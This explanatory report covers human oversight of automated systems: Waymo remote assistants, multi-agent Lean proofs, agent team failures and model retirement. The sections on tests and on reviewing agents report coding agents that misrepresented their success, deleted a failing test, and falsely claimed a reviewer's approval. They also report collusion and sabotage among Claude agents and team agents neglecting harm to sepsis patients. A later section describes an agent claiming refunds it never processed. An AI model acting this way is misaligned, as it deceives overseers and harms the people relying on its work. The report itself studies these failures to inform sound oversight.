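Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations, described how remote assistants help the company's cars in a February 2026 letter to Senator Edward Markey. If a delivery truck blocks a narrow street, for example, the car sends a request, and the system assigns it to an available assistant certified for that type of request. The assistant studies the scene and suggests a path around the truck. The car checks the suggestion against its own sensor data, then follows it, delays or rejects it. The assistant is then available again, and the next request may come from a different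 car.

In one of Waymo's demonstration videos, a remote assistant suggested a path, but the car waited because a cyclist was about to enter it. Once the road was clear, the car reversed to make room, then rejoined the road when the assistant proposed it.

Remote assistants answer a car's request in "a matter of seconds" on average, and the car keeps making its own driving decisions in the meantime. According to McNamara, the car usually resolves the question before the assistant replies. Some requests aren't about driving, such as checks on whether the car is empty or clean.

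The most senior assistants form a separate Event Response Team, based entirely in the United States. After a collision, they talk to the passenger and the police, collect data for regulators and arrange towing. If a car has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road, they can also prompt it to move forward at 2 miles per hour until it is out of traffic. As of February, nobody had done this outside training.

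All assistants need a driving licence and at least five years of clean driving history, and must pass drug, colour vision and spatial recognition tests. They take a separate certification test for each type of request, and the software gives them only the tools they have qualified to use. They retrain every six months. An assistant who makes a mistake loses certification immediately and can't return to live work without further training.

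Supervisors measure how accurate the assistants are and how long they take, and check the quality of a sample of cases. In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD audited the programme over several days at one site and confirmed that it followed the industry's guidelines. The audit is good evidence that the training exists and that staff follow the procedures, but it doesn't measure how often the assistants' advice is wrong.

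### How many cars each assistant supports

In February 2026, about 70 assistants were on duty at any given time, including the Event Response Team, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). The fleet had 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 per assistant on duty, and each week it gave over 400,000 rides and drove over four million miles. Seventy people on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, so the fleet gave about 34 rides per staff-hour.

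The figure of 43 cars per assistant overstates how many active cars each person supported, because many of the 3,000 were parked or charging. The fleet's four million miles a week come to about 23,800 miles each hour. If cars on the road average 15 miles per hour, including stops, about 1,600 are out at a typical moment, or 23 per assistant. At an average of 10 miles per hour there would be 34 cars per assistant, and at 20 miles per hour there would be 17.

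Rides per staff-hour avoids this problem, since parked cars give no rides. But it leaves out the driving between rides, when cars can also need help. Neither ratio shows how many people Waymo has to employ. Keeping 70 people on duty day and night takes about 300 employees working 40 hours a week, before allowing for holidays and sick leave.

The fleet has grown since February. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (Dimauro, 2026) reported that it had reached 4,000 vehicles by October, and *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reported that it was giving more than half a million rides a week in November. Waymo does not appear to have published a newer count of assistants. If 70 were still on duty, each would support about 57 vehicles. Waymo plans to have 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027, which would require about 470 assistants on duty at February's ratio. McNamara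 expects to need fewer per car because software improvements have reduced the number of requests per mile.

The number of requests would be the best measure of the assistants' workload, but Waymo keeps it confidential. A partial substitute is available in California, where the Public Utilities Commission requires operators to report cases in which cars "have stopped and are not moving when they should be" (CPUC, *AV Program Quarterly Reporting*). *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo's remote team helped a car in 161,824 stops in the third quarter of 2026. That is about 4 per 100 rides, or 4.9 per 1,000 miles.

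If the whole fleet had stopped at that rate in February, each assistant would have dealt with about 1.7 stops an hour. Even at five minutes each, these stops would have taken up only 14 percent of the assistants' time. Presumably they spent most of the rest on shorter requests, routine checks and waiting for the next request. The rate per mile was the same in the second and third quarters, so it doesn't show the improvement McNamara described. But two quarters is a short period, and requests that the car resolves without a long stop could have become rarer.

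### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send an assistant a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and wait for the answer. In a filing with the state commission, Waymo (2026) says that requests began to far exceed their usual number at about 5 p.m. Replies slowed, and some cars stood at intersections on already congested streets. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

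Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the area affected by the blackout and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Across California, Waymo's cars averaged about 1,760 remote assistance stops a day in the third quarter of 2026, when they were driving far more miles. The car drove on by itself after more than 96 percent of the blackout stops, and people had to retrieve it after the rest. Waymo points out that some of the blackout stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic.

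Waymo knew of two cars that emergency workers had to move. San Francisco reported three events in which driverless cars directly affected the fire department's response, and said emergency dispatchers waited a long time when they needed Waymo's help. At a conference with the commission in January, a Waymo representative had declined to say how many cars stalled, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The company released the number three weeks later.

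A ratio of cars to assistants is reliable only if the cars need help at different times. In the blackout, hundreds of them requested help with the same problem at once. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals. Staff can also mark an area as blacked out, which informs every car there, so fewer have to request help. For a problem that affects many cars, this is probably more useful than a few extra assistants.

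### Senator Markey's investigation

McNamara's letter was a response to an investigation that Markey, a Democrat from Massachusetts, opened on 3 February 2026. He sent 14 questions to seven companies that operate self-driving vehicles. The results appeared on 31 March in the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). Practices differed widely, as the companies' letters and follow-up answers show:

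| Company | Where assistants work | Can they drive the vehicle? | Shift | One-way delay in milliseconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | No | 12 hours | Not given |
| May Mobility | Michigan | No | 7¾ hours | 100–140, at worst 500 |
| Motional | Nevada | No | Not given | 300 to the assistant, 80 back |
| Nuro | United States | No | Not given | 200 |
| Tesla | Texas, California | Up to 10 mph, as a last resort | 7½ hours of active work | Not given |
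| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | No, apart from the 2 mph tool | About 9 hours | 150 from the US, 250 from abroad |
| Zoox | United States | No | Not given | At worst 333 |

May Mobility gives its assistants a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) describes 12-hour day and night shifts, with lunch and other breaks, at Aurora, which runs driverless trucks. No federal standard covers this work, and none of the companies published evidence that its schedule keeps people alert.

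About half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines, and they need a Philippine driving licence rather than an American one. Markey's office considers this a safety risk and also objects to the longer delay. McNamara replies that the overseas staff learn local US road rules and that the most complex cases go to the American team. He adds that the delay depends more on network connections than on distance, since Waymo's two US sites have the same delay despite being over 1,000 miles apart.

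The delay seems a minor issue. A connection to the Philippines adds about a fifth of a second to a round trip, while the assistant needs seconds to assess the scene and respond. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established a limit for remote advice. Waymo's figures are medians, though, so the slowest connections may be much slower. Its assistants have instructions to escalate when the connection is slow, and the car should look for a safe place to pull over if the connection is unstable.

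None of the seven companies would say how often people intervene. McNamara argued that the number would help competitors and isn't "material to understanding the performance" of the driving software, since cars resolve most requests without an answer. Even if that is true, judging whether 70 assistants are enough requires knowing how many requests they receive and how many go unanswered for too long.

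All the companies assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. But the National Transportation Safety Board found that a Waymo car had relied on incorrect information from an assistant and illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. Markey's office asks whether the assistant lacked a US licence or was looking at out-of-date images, but neither would explain why the car accepted the advice.

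A car may be least able to refuse advice when it needs help. It can reject a path that crosses a cyclist because it has detected the cyclist, but if it asks a person what a stopped bus is doing, it has less basis for rejecting a wrong answer. One incident doesn't show how often this happens. When Markey asked for a list of incidents involving remote assistance, Waymo treated the information as confidential, and Motional said it had had no such incidents.

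Waymo's broader defence is that its assistants only advise the car, which makes the decisions. Sataua reports Waymo's claim that, over more than 270 million miles, its cars had 82 percent fewer crashes that caused injuries than comparable human drivers. This record covers the cars and their assistants together, so it can't be used to tell whether the advice made the cars safer. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, cautions that the software has changed since many of those miles were driven.

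Politicians from both parties have asked for federal scrutiny. Republican representative Buddy Carter asked the Transportation Department to investigate the workers in the Philippines, according to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Democratic senator Edward Markey asked the federal road safety agency to examine the whole industry and said he was writing a bill with rules on assistants' location, qualifications and delay (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

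### Cars that drive into closed roads

Remote assistants can help only with problems the car recognises. On 5 November 2026 three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, California. In a separate incident, a Waymo car tried to get around Highway Patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred it on 11 November. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets. The company said there were no injuries or collisions.

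The problem had occurred before. In June, Waymo had recalled nearly 4,000 cars after several drove past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). Waymo had paused freeway rides in May and gradually resumed them from late July.

More remote assistants would not help when a car enters a construction site without requesting assistance. Waymo would have to make the software better at detecting closures, or use something besides the car's own uncertainty to trigger requests, such as a map of current roadworks.

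### What an office can copy

A manufacturer with many invoice agents could use a similar pool of clerks. One clerk might have permission to settle missing deliveries, and another to approve foreign payments. A separate team could handle fraud. The manufacturer could also prepare for a surge like the one during the blackout. If a large supplier changes its invoice format, hundreds of invoices may reach the clerks in one morning. An alert would let the agents' owner pause them and correct their instructions once, so that clerks don't have to answer the same question repeatedly.

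Waymo's ratios are much less useful to an office. An assistant can often judge a blocked street in seconds because most of the relevant facts are in view, but a clerk with a disputed invoice may have to read the order, the delivery record and a month of emails. Ten agents that each escalate one difficult dispute an hour could keep several clerks busy.

A car can also usually stop safely when no remote assistant answers, although the blackout showed that a stopped car may block a fire engine. An agent that pays invoices can wait harmlessly before making a payment. But an agent that stops halfway through moving supplier records to a new database may leave some suppliers in both systems and others in neither. Its developers have to decide where it can pause and how to undo unfinished work.

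The larger difference is in detecting when help is needed. Waymo's software does one job, with sensors built for it, and still misses some closed roads. An office agent may have no comparable signal that it has misread a contract or accepted a forged invoice. Its mistakes are also harder for other people to see. A car stuck at an intersection soon attracts attention from passengers, drivers and the police, but a wrong payment may go unnoticed until an audit.

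## Teams of agents directed by one person

Waymo's cars each do a separate job, but agents in a team build on one another's work, so one agent's mistake can mislead the rest. In August 2026 dozens of agents at Anthropic spent 11 days writing a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. One researcher, Tianyi Peng, occasionally directed them. The theorem, which Andrew Wiles first proved in 1995, states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2.

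The result, described in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), has 13 million lines of code. Peng would have needed about 3,600 hours, or nearly two working years, to read it at one line per second.

### How the agents divided the proof

Several early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The team then moved to Prove2Me, a platform that Peng and colleagues at Columbia University had designed. It keeps a shared graph that links each statement to the smaller statements it depends on. Any agent could split a hard statement into smaller ones, and other agents could look up the unproved ones that were ready to work on, according to Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026). Each proof had its own file, so many agents could work in parallel without editing the same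 one.

This structure suits what agents currently do well. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents cooperate efficiently when they can treat each other as tools with well-defined inputs and outputs, but struggle when they have to deal with each other as long-lived peers with no clear hierarchy. In Prove2Me, an agent needed to know only which statement to prove and which other statements it could use.

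The agents also coordinated their work. They passed tasks to one another, estimated how long each would take, and usually checked that a statement was true before any agent tried to prove it. Their estimates were poor. One agent took two hours and 16 minutes to finish a task estimated at "weeks".

### What the people looked at

Peng mostly set priorities, for example by asking the agents to finish a theorem of Barry Mazur's soon. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, a timeline of the project, people wrote no mathematics and only one line of Lean, the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem. Peng had some help, as a small team started the run and at least one human reviewer commented on the argument.

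On the last evening, someone asked in the team's chat whether the whole theorem was done. An agent replied that the platform had marked every part as proved, but that the independent recheck had not yet been done. The recheck was needed because Prove2Me checks each proof separately and assumes the smaller statements it relies on are true. Over the next two days, the team recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform and then built them as a single project. Two outside checking programs also accepted the proof, and one confirmed that it proved the intended theorem.

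### Why one person could direct so many agents

The agents reviewed each other's work but missed some errors. On the last day, one agent approved a false statement after reasoning about a case without computing it. Another agent computed the case and found a counterexample. That evening, an agent objected to a second false statement that had passed review.

Even if nobody had caught these errors, they could not have entered the finished proof, because Lean would have rejected any proof of a false statement. The agents would have lost time. People therefore had to make sure that the one-line goal was right and that the checking programs were sound, and doubling the number of agents would not have given them more to read.

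Lean does not check whether code is tidy or useful. About two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeat one from another file word for word. When the team moved the proof to a newer version of Lean, 19 percent of the files needed individual repairs. Software like this would be expensive for a company to maintain for years. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician with a five-year grant to formalise the same theorem, praised the achievement but said that we learn nothing about mathematics from it, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*.

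### A thousand agents and no researcher

In November Anthropic reported a second run, in which 1,000 agents reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours without Prove2Me or any direction from a researcher. One agent, the lead, was told to split up the problem and assign the parts. The other 999, the helpers, were to ask the lead if a task was unclear. They used a shared database to claim tasks, exchange notes and record finished work.

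People had done much of the directing in advance. They gave the team 60 statements to prove as milestones, the definitions used in those statements, a one-sentence outline of the proof, and 47 lemmas proved in the first run. A firm that wants a team to work unattended would need to prepare the team's task just as carefully.

The larger team wrote a third as many tokens (the units of text a model produces) as the first. If the "dozens" of agents in the first run numbered 50, each wrote about six times as many tokens per hour as an agent in the second. Many of the 1,000 agents may have spent much of their time waiting, so the headcount is again a poor measure of the work done.

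A proof checker also can't prevent agents from damaging computers or leaking data while they work, so each of the 1,000 agents ran in a sandbox without internet access. An automated check examined every command and file edit before it took effect, and a separate monitor reviewed the team's actions. Martin calls the run a toy experiment, and it shows what a team can do on one unusually well-defined problem.

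### Axiom's larger project

The start-up Axiom Math took on a bigger proof, the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which runs to about 15,000 pages. In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company reports that its staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days and produced 43.1 million lines of Lean.

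The agents started from a blueprint with 108 milestones. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues have published the blueprint as an interactive map in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. The work consisted of about 380 smaller tasks, according to Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), a Chinese news article.

Axiom's project needed more people than Anthropic's. Cureton and colleagues list 31 contributors, so a team of 60 agents would have had about two per person. Some contributors probably built software rather than supervising agents, but clearly no one person supervised the whole team.

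The project also had to deal with 34 noteworthy faults in the published proof, the most serious in an argument for a result called the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Lean can reject a faulty step, but somebody then has to decide whether to repair it, find another route or change the goal. Axiom found another route, which involved proving a new result, and consulted experts whose work the classification rests on. An office has the same difficulty when its instructions contradict each other. If the manufacturer's contract and its price list disagree, a program can flag the mismatch, but a person has to decide which price to pay.

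### Which business tasks have a comparable check

A firm can give one person a similar span if a program can judge the whole result, the agents can't alter that program, and it runs before a mistake does harm. Few business tasks meet all three conditions:

| Task | What a program can check | What a person still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Moving supplier records to a new database | Every record arrives once and unchanged | Whether the old records were right |
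| Rewriting an old program in a newer language | Both versions give the same results on recorded inputs | Unusual inputs, and whether staff can maintain the code |
| Paying invoices | The amount matches the order and the delivery record | Whether the invoice is genuine, and who is right in a dispute |
| Reviewing a contract | Names, dates and cross-references agree | Whether the terms are acceptable |
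| Choosing a market to enter | Arithmetic in the forecast | Almost everything else |

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework prepared for the Australian government, similarly distinguishes software work, where programs can verify much of what agents produce and errors surface quickly, from legal work, which a qualified practitioner needs to assess.

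Passing tests does not prove that software is correct. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how Carlini, an Anthropic researcher, had 16 agents write a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. The agents worked without active human intervention, at a cost of $20,000, and their compiler can build the core of the Linux operating system. Building Linux is a demanding test, but a compiler that passes it may still mishandle other programs.

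Agents can also tamper with checks they control. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2 percent. One agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported that the tests were converted. A person who saw only the summary and the passing tests would have approved the work.

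### When nobody in the team is responsible for the whole

Splitting up work is riskier when no program checks the combined result. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) used five Claude models to compare single agents with teams running on the same model. In the two software tasks, a project manager agent divided the job into eight parts and gave each to a coding agent.

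One task was to build a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The goals were to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, but the budget covered treatment for only 14, so the agents had to either miss at least half the cases or overspend.

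With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, teams caught sepsis cases at a rate 59 percentage points lower than single agents did, missing about 16 more patients out of 28. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

The ranking was different on a second task, in which agents recommended news articles and had to weigh views against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17. In a third set of tasks, writing consulting proposals, Opus 4.1 teams scored clearly worse on ethics, but most other models showed smaller gaps. A firm therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or from the same team's results on another task.

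Srinivasan and colleagues had an AI model read the agents' transcripts to find out why teams did worse. In the sepsis task, teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data and to discover that it missed patients. Teams that did discover the problem were less likely to try to fix it, and some agents ignored it, explained it away or left it to another agent. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. Once the researchers adjusted for whether any agent had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it, the difference shrank to 4 points.

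These behaviours seem to explain most of the gap in the sepsis task but much less of it in the news task. The evidence is weaker because the model that labelled the transcripts had access to each run's outcome. Although it had to support its labels with quotations, it may have searched the bad runs more thoroughly for neglect.

The researchers then tried several remedies:

- A group chat helped somewhat with the two strongest models, but not reliably.
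- Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system.
- A safety lead, one coding agent with responsibility for the whole program and permission to change any file, usually helped a great deal.
- A safety specification, which the project manager wrote and shared before dividing the work, helped modestly by itself.

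The most reliable remedy was to use both the lead and the specification. In the sepsis task, this raised the score by 32 points over an ordinary team, slightly more than working alone did. Reviewers may have failed because they could only ask for changes to one part, while the lead could repair the whole.

The tasks were artificial and used only Claude models, and the researchers treated the single agent's choice as the right one. Catching more sepsis cases also costs more money, so a firm that appoints a safety lead is deciding how to make that trade-off and should do so openly. The manufacturer's four agents, which read, match, write to suppliers and prepare payments, could each do their part correctly and still pay a fraudster. One of them should be assigned to check the complete payment and have the power to stop it, while the human owner still answers for the result.

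### When review becomes a formality

Reid and colleagues include "oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the failures that concern AI safety researchers. This can happen in an office without anyone deciding to stop reviewing. Suppose a lawyer needs 12 minutes to check a contract summary, and so can check 40 in an eight-hour day. If a team of agents produces 400 a day, 1,800 will be waiting after a five-day week. To keep up, the lawyer would have to approve one every 72 seconds. The firm's records would then show that a qualified person had approved every summary, though the lawyer had hardly read them.

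Adding agents makes this worse unless the firm adds reviewers or a better check. A firm that runs all the agents itself can also slow them down, for example by stopping the team from starting new summaries once 40 are waiting for review. Or it could let most summaries through unread and have the lawyer examine a random 40 properly, which would show how common errors are but not stop most of them.

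### Agents that check other agents

The obvious way to review so much work is to have agents do it. They can read everything, and in Anthropic's experiment an automated check caught far more of the planted commands than people did. In the Fermat project, agents caught false statements that other agents had approved. The agents presumably all ran on the same model, so copies of a model don't always make the same mistakes.

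Two reviewing agents probably miss some of the same errors, however, and a second reviewer adds little protection against those. Suppose a team makes 1,000 errors and a reviewing agent misses 100 of them. If a second agent also misses 10 percent, and its misses are unrelated to the first one's, 10 errors remain. But if neither agent can recognise 60 of those 100, at least 60 remain. Each agent catches 90 percent of the errors in both cases, so a firm couldn't tell the two cases apart by testing the agents separately.

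Agents may also evade each other's checks. Anthropic reports collusion and sabotage in its experiments with groups of Claude agents, and Zhang found coding agents that falsely claimed a reviewing agent's approval. Approvals should therefore come directly from the reviewer, through a system that the agent under review can't edit. Adding layers of reviewers also puts the person directing the agents further from the work.

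A reviewing agent is more useful if it works differently from the agent it checks. The Fermat agent that found the counterexample did so by calculating instead of repeating the argument. Similarly, the manufacturer could have a reviewing agent calculate each payment from the original order and delivery record, without seeing the first agent's explanation. Using another company's model may also help, although models trained on similar data can miss the same errors. The manufacturer could test for this by planting errors in old invoices and counting how many the reviewing agent catches that the first agent missed.

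## Replacing the model inside a working agent

When a provider retires or replaces the model inside an agent, the agent can stop working or behave differently even though its owner has changed nothing. Anthropic, for example, retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November 2026, 14 months after releasing it. Any agent that still calls that model through Anthropic now gets an error.

### How much notice firms get

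OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it shuts down a generally available model and three months for specialised variants, but may give only two weeks for previews. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* sets a minimum of 60 days. Firms that rent these models through a cloud company have to follow that company's dates. For models that joined Amazon's hosting service, Bedrock, on or after 7 September 2026, AWS's *Model lifecycle* sets a notice period of six months for most and 45 days for the rest. For older models, *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* sets a minimum of six months.

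| Where the firm gets the model | Model | Notice | Last day |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 September 2026 | 30 November 2026 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | 23 November 2026 | 22 January 2027 |
| Amazon Bedrock | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8 October 2026 | 8 April 2027 |

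A firm that uses Sonnet 4.5 through Bedrock has four months longer to replace it than Anthropic's direct customers do, though it may have to pay more from 8 January.

Actual notice can be shorter than the general policy suggests. OpenAI gave three months for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and did not say why the six-month rule didn't apply. AWS's schedule shows five weeks for Claude 3 Haiku in Mumbai, Seoul and Singapore. AWS also warns that customers may lose access to an outgoing model after 15 days without using it, which could cut off an agent that runs only at the end of each month. The owner needs to look up the retirement date for each model, host and region.

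Many developers miss the shutdown dates of the models they use. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched GitHub for code changes that moved applications off retired models. An estimated 82 percent of these changes came after the shutdown date. The share was 89 percent for Anthropic's models, but about 13 percent for an OpenAI service that closed after a year's notice. Developers who had been through an earlier retirement were no more punctual the next time.

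These figures probably make firms look worse than they are. The search covered public code, much of it presumably from hobby projects. It found only changes whose description named the old model, so it would miss a team that upgraded early and wrote "use better model". In a hand-checked sample of late changes, only 40 percent repaired something that had broken.

But some of the failures were hard to notice. In one application that identified dog breeds, the error-handling code returned "Golden Retriever" every time after the model disappeared. An invoice agent with a similar fault could report "no discrepancy" for every invoice.

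### Fixed versions and names that move

Developers choose a model by putting its name in their code. A dated name such as "claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929" always refers to the same version. Some undated names point to whichever version the provider currently offers, so the model behind them can change overnight. Others are fixed, such as Anthropic's "claude-opus-4-5", which refers to the same model as its dated equivalent and retires at the same time.

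Cloud companies can also replace the model themselves. Microsoft offers three settings for its standard deployments: upgrade when a new default version appears, upgrade only when the current version retires, or never upgrade. With the last setting, the agent stops working on the retirement date. When Microsoft retired two versions of GPT-4o on 31 March 2026, it moved standard deployments to GPT-5.1, a model from the next generation.

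A fixed model version gives the owner time to test a replacement, but somebody has to switch the agent over before that version expires, or the agent will stop working. Automatic upgrades avoid the outage but let an untested model do live work. For the manufacturer's invoice agent, an outage is the better outcome, because unpaid invoices pile up visibly and wrong payments don't. A tool that suggests titles for meeting notes could safely be upgraded automatically. Microsoft similarly recommends manual upgrades with explicit certification for high-risk uses and automatic upgrades for low-risk ones.

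Even a fixed model version may behave differently from day to day. In a small manual test, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4's code for a database function passed every test one day and failed one the next. The paper suggests that an unannounced change in the provider's systems may be the cause. Randomness could also explain it, because a model can write different code each time for the same request.

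### Why a better model can make an agent worse

Developers spend months fitting an agent to one model. They add instructions to correct the model's usual mistakes, write software that relies on a certain answer format, and build tests around those mistakes. A new model may make different mistakes and format its answers differently.

One of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed, whose agent assists with software development from start to finish, dealt with this by running old models alongside new ones. A team can then move one task at a time and leave the others on the model that works. But it has to maintain two sets of instructions and tests, and the arrangement ends when the provider retires the old model. Interviewees also gave upgrades as a reason to avoid fine-tuning (training a model further on a firm's own data), because they would have to repeat it for each new version.

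A new model can score higher on average and still do worse on some questions. Xu and Wu (2026) measured this in *What Aggregate Scores Miss* by putting 900 questions to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 50 times each, and changing nothing except the model. They counted a question as reliably better or worse only if its success rate moved by at least 20 percentage points and the change was unlikely to be due to chance. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the average score on following instructions rose by 1.9 points, but 8.3 percent of the questions became reliably worse and 11.3 percent reliably better.

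An invoice agent would probably see smaller shifts, because Xu and Wu deliberately chose tests that the models sometimes failed. Questions that every model answers correctly can't reveal a change. The pattern should still worry an owner, since the invoices that the new model handles worse may all come from one important supplier.

Much of the trouble with replacing a model comes from the format of its answers rather than its intelligence. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the instruction-following score fell by 3.9 points under strict marking, but by only 0.04 points when the marking forgave small formatting differences. A person reading the answers might not notice any decline, but a payment system that expects only a number would fail if the model put a polite sentence in front of it.

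Replacing the model can also break tool use. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 occasionally writes a tool request as ordinary text when its reasoning is switched off. The surrounding software might then display the request instead of carrying it out. Some new models also reject settings that older ones accepted, so changing the model's name in the code isn't always enough.

The model that grades an agent's work can change too. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026), models judged how relevant documents were to a search. With one set of instructions, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite was more accurate overall than its predecessor, but it misjudged 5.7 percent of the cases the older model had judged correctly. A firm that replaces its agent's model and its grading model at the same time can't tell which change affected the score. It should replace one first,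 or have the new grader rescore the old agent's answers.

### How Verint replaced Claude 3 Haiku

Verint, an American company that sells software for customer service centres, has published one of the few detailed accounts of such a replacement. Its system searches a client's documents and drafts answers for the centre's staff about 5.3 million times a month. It is simpler than most agents because it only answers questions. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) compares 11 possible successors to Claude 3 Haiku, which was approaching retirement. All 11 had passed Verint's checks on privacy, bias, licensing and cost.

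The team rejected two OpenAI models because they could not reliably produce the required format. Qwen3-32B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, had the same problem until the team added examples to its instructions. The team also rejected three models because it could not be confident that they answered better than the old one, and a fourth because it was too slow. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the best answers of the remaining five, but it cost more and was unavailable in three of the four non-American regions that Verint lists. Verint chose Qwen3-32B for most of the work and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite for processing files, so it now has to track the retirement dates of two models instead of one.

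The team had fewer than a hundred test questions of its own, plus 200 from a public collection, and used an AI model to grade the answers. It first checked the grader against human judgement. On Verint's own questions, the best grader accepted about 90 percent of the right answers but also 38 percent of the wrong ones. If *c* is the true share of right answers, the share that this grader accepts is

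0.90*c* + 0.38(1 − *c*)

The grader would give a model that is right 80 percent of the time a score of about 80 percent, but it would give one that is right 90 percent of the time only 85. Scores therefore change by about half as much as accuracy, whether it improves or declines. Casey and colleagues corrected for this and estimated that Qwen3-32B's accuracy on Verint's questions was about 10 percentage points higher than the old model's, with a 90 percent interval from 4 to 16 points.

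In Verint's tests, the old instructions also worked surprisingly well with new models. Rewriting them, whether by hand or with automatic tools, did not clearly improve results for Nova 2 Lite. A firm should therefore test its existing instructions before spending weeks on new ones. None of the six steps in Verint's method involves live customers, so the results show only that the new models did well on a few hundred prepared questions.

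### A careful replacement, step by step

Suppose the manufacturer learns that its invoice agent's model will be retired in 60 days. Someone first has to find every place that uses the model. In Kim's sample, a quarter of the changes affected three or more files.

Engineers next run the regression test of old invoices on both versions, then correct the instructions and repeat the test until the new version passes. Each invoice needs more than one run, because a model can succeed by luck. Xu and Wu cite an earlier study of smaller models in which single runs missed 42 percent of the reliable changes. *Prompt Migration* (2025) reports that the software company Tursio needed a couple of months for its first replacement and a couple of weeks once it had a method. A first replacement that slow would use up all of Anthropic's notice period.

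Engineers at the software company Intercom test changes to Fin, its customer service agent, by replaying a few thousand past conversations through the current and proposed versions. They read some of the answers side by side and have several AI models grade the rest. This catches problems that nobody thought to test for. In 2024 the team gave Fin the whole conversation to read instead of a summary, which seemed an obvious improvement. Fin then began telling customers that it had processed refunds, which it had no way to do. The team needed about two months to fix this.

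After the regression test, the firm can run the new version on live cases without acting on its output. For example, the old agent pays an invoice while the new one works on a copy and records what it would have paid. The engineers have to disconnect the new version from every tool that sends or changes anything, or the supplier will get two emails. The comparison ends if the new version would have asked the supplier a different question, because nobody knows what the supplier would have replied.

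The firm then gives the new version a small share of the real work. Fin may start at 1 percent and raise the share if errors and response times look normal. The manufacturer should randomly assign each supplier, rather than each invoice, to a version so that no supplier deals with two versions at once.

During this stage the owner compares the two versions on a measure chosen in advance, to avoid the temptation to pick whichever result looks best. Fin's main measure is the share of conversations the agent resolves, but the team also looks at satisfaction, invented answers and cost. It has held back versions that resolved more conversations because they were worse at handing customers over to human staff. Fin's account deserves some caution, because the company now sells these methods. Intercom's customers can test a change, compare it with the current version and pause it partway through,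 according to Intercom's *Announcing Evals and Releases*.

Rollback means returning to the old version if the new one does badly. The owner should write down beforehand what would trigger it, such as two wrong payments above €1,000 in a week. Rolling back doesn't recover money already paid out. It also becomes impossible once the provider retires the old version, so the manufacturer needs to begin the live stage several weeks before that deadline. When the new version has handled all the work for long enough, engineers can remove the old one, along with any settings and access that only it needed.

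### How many cases a comparison needs

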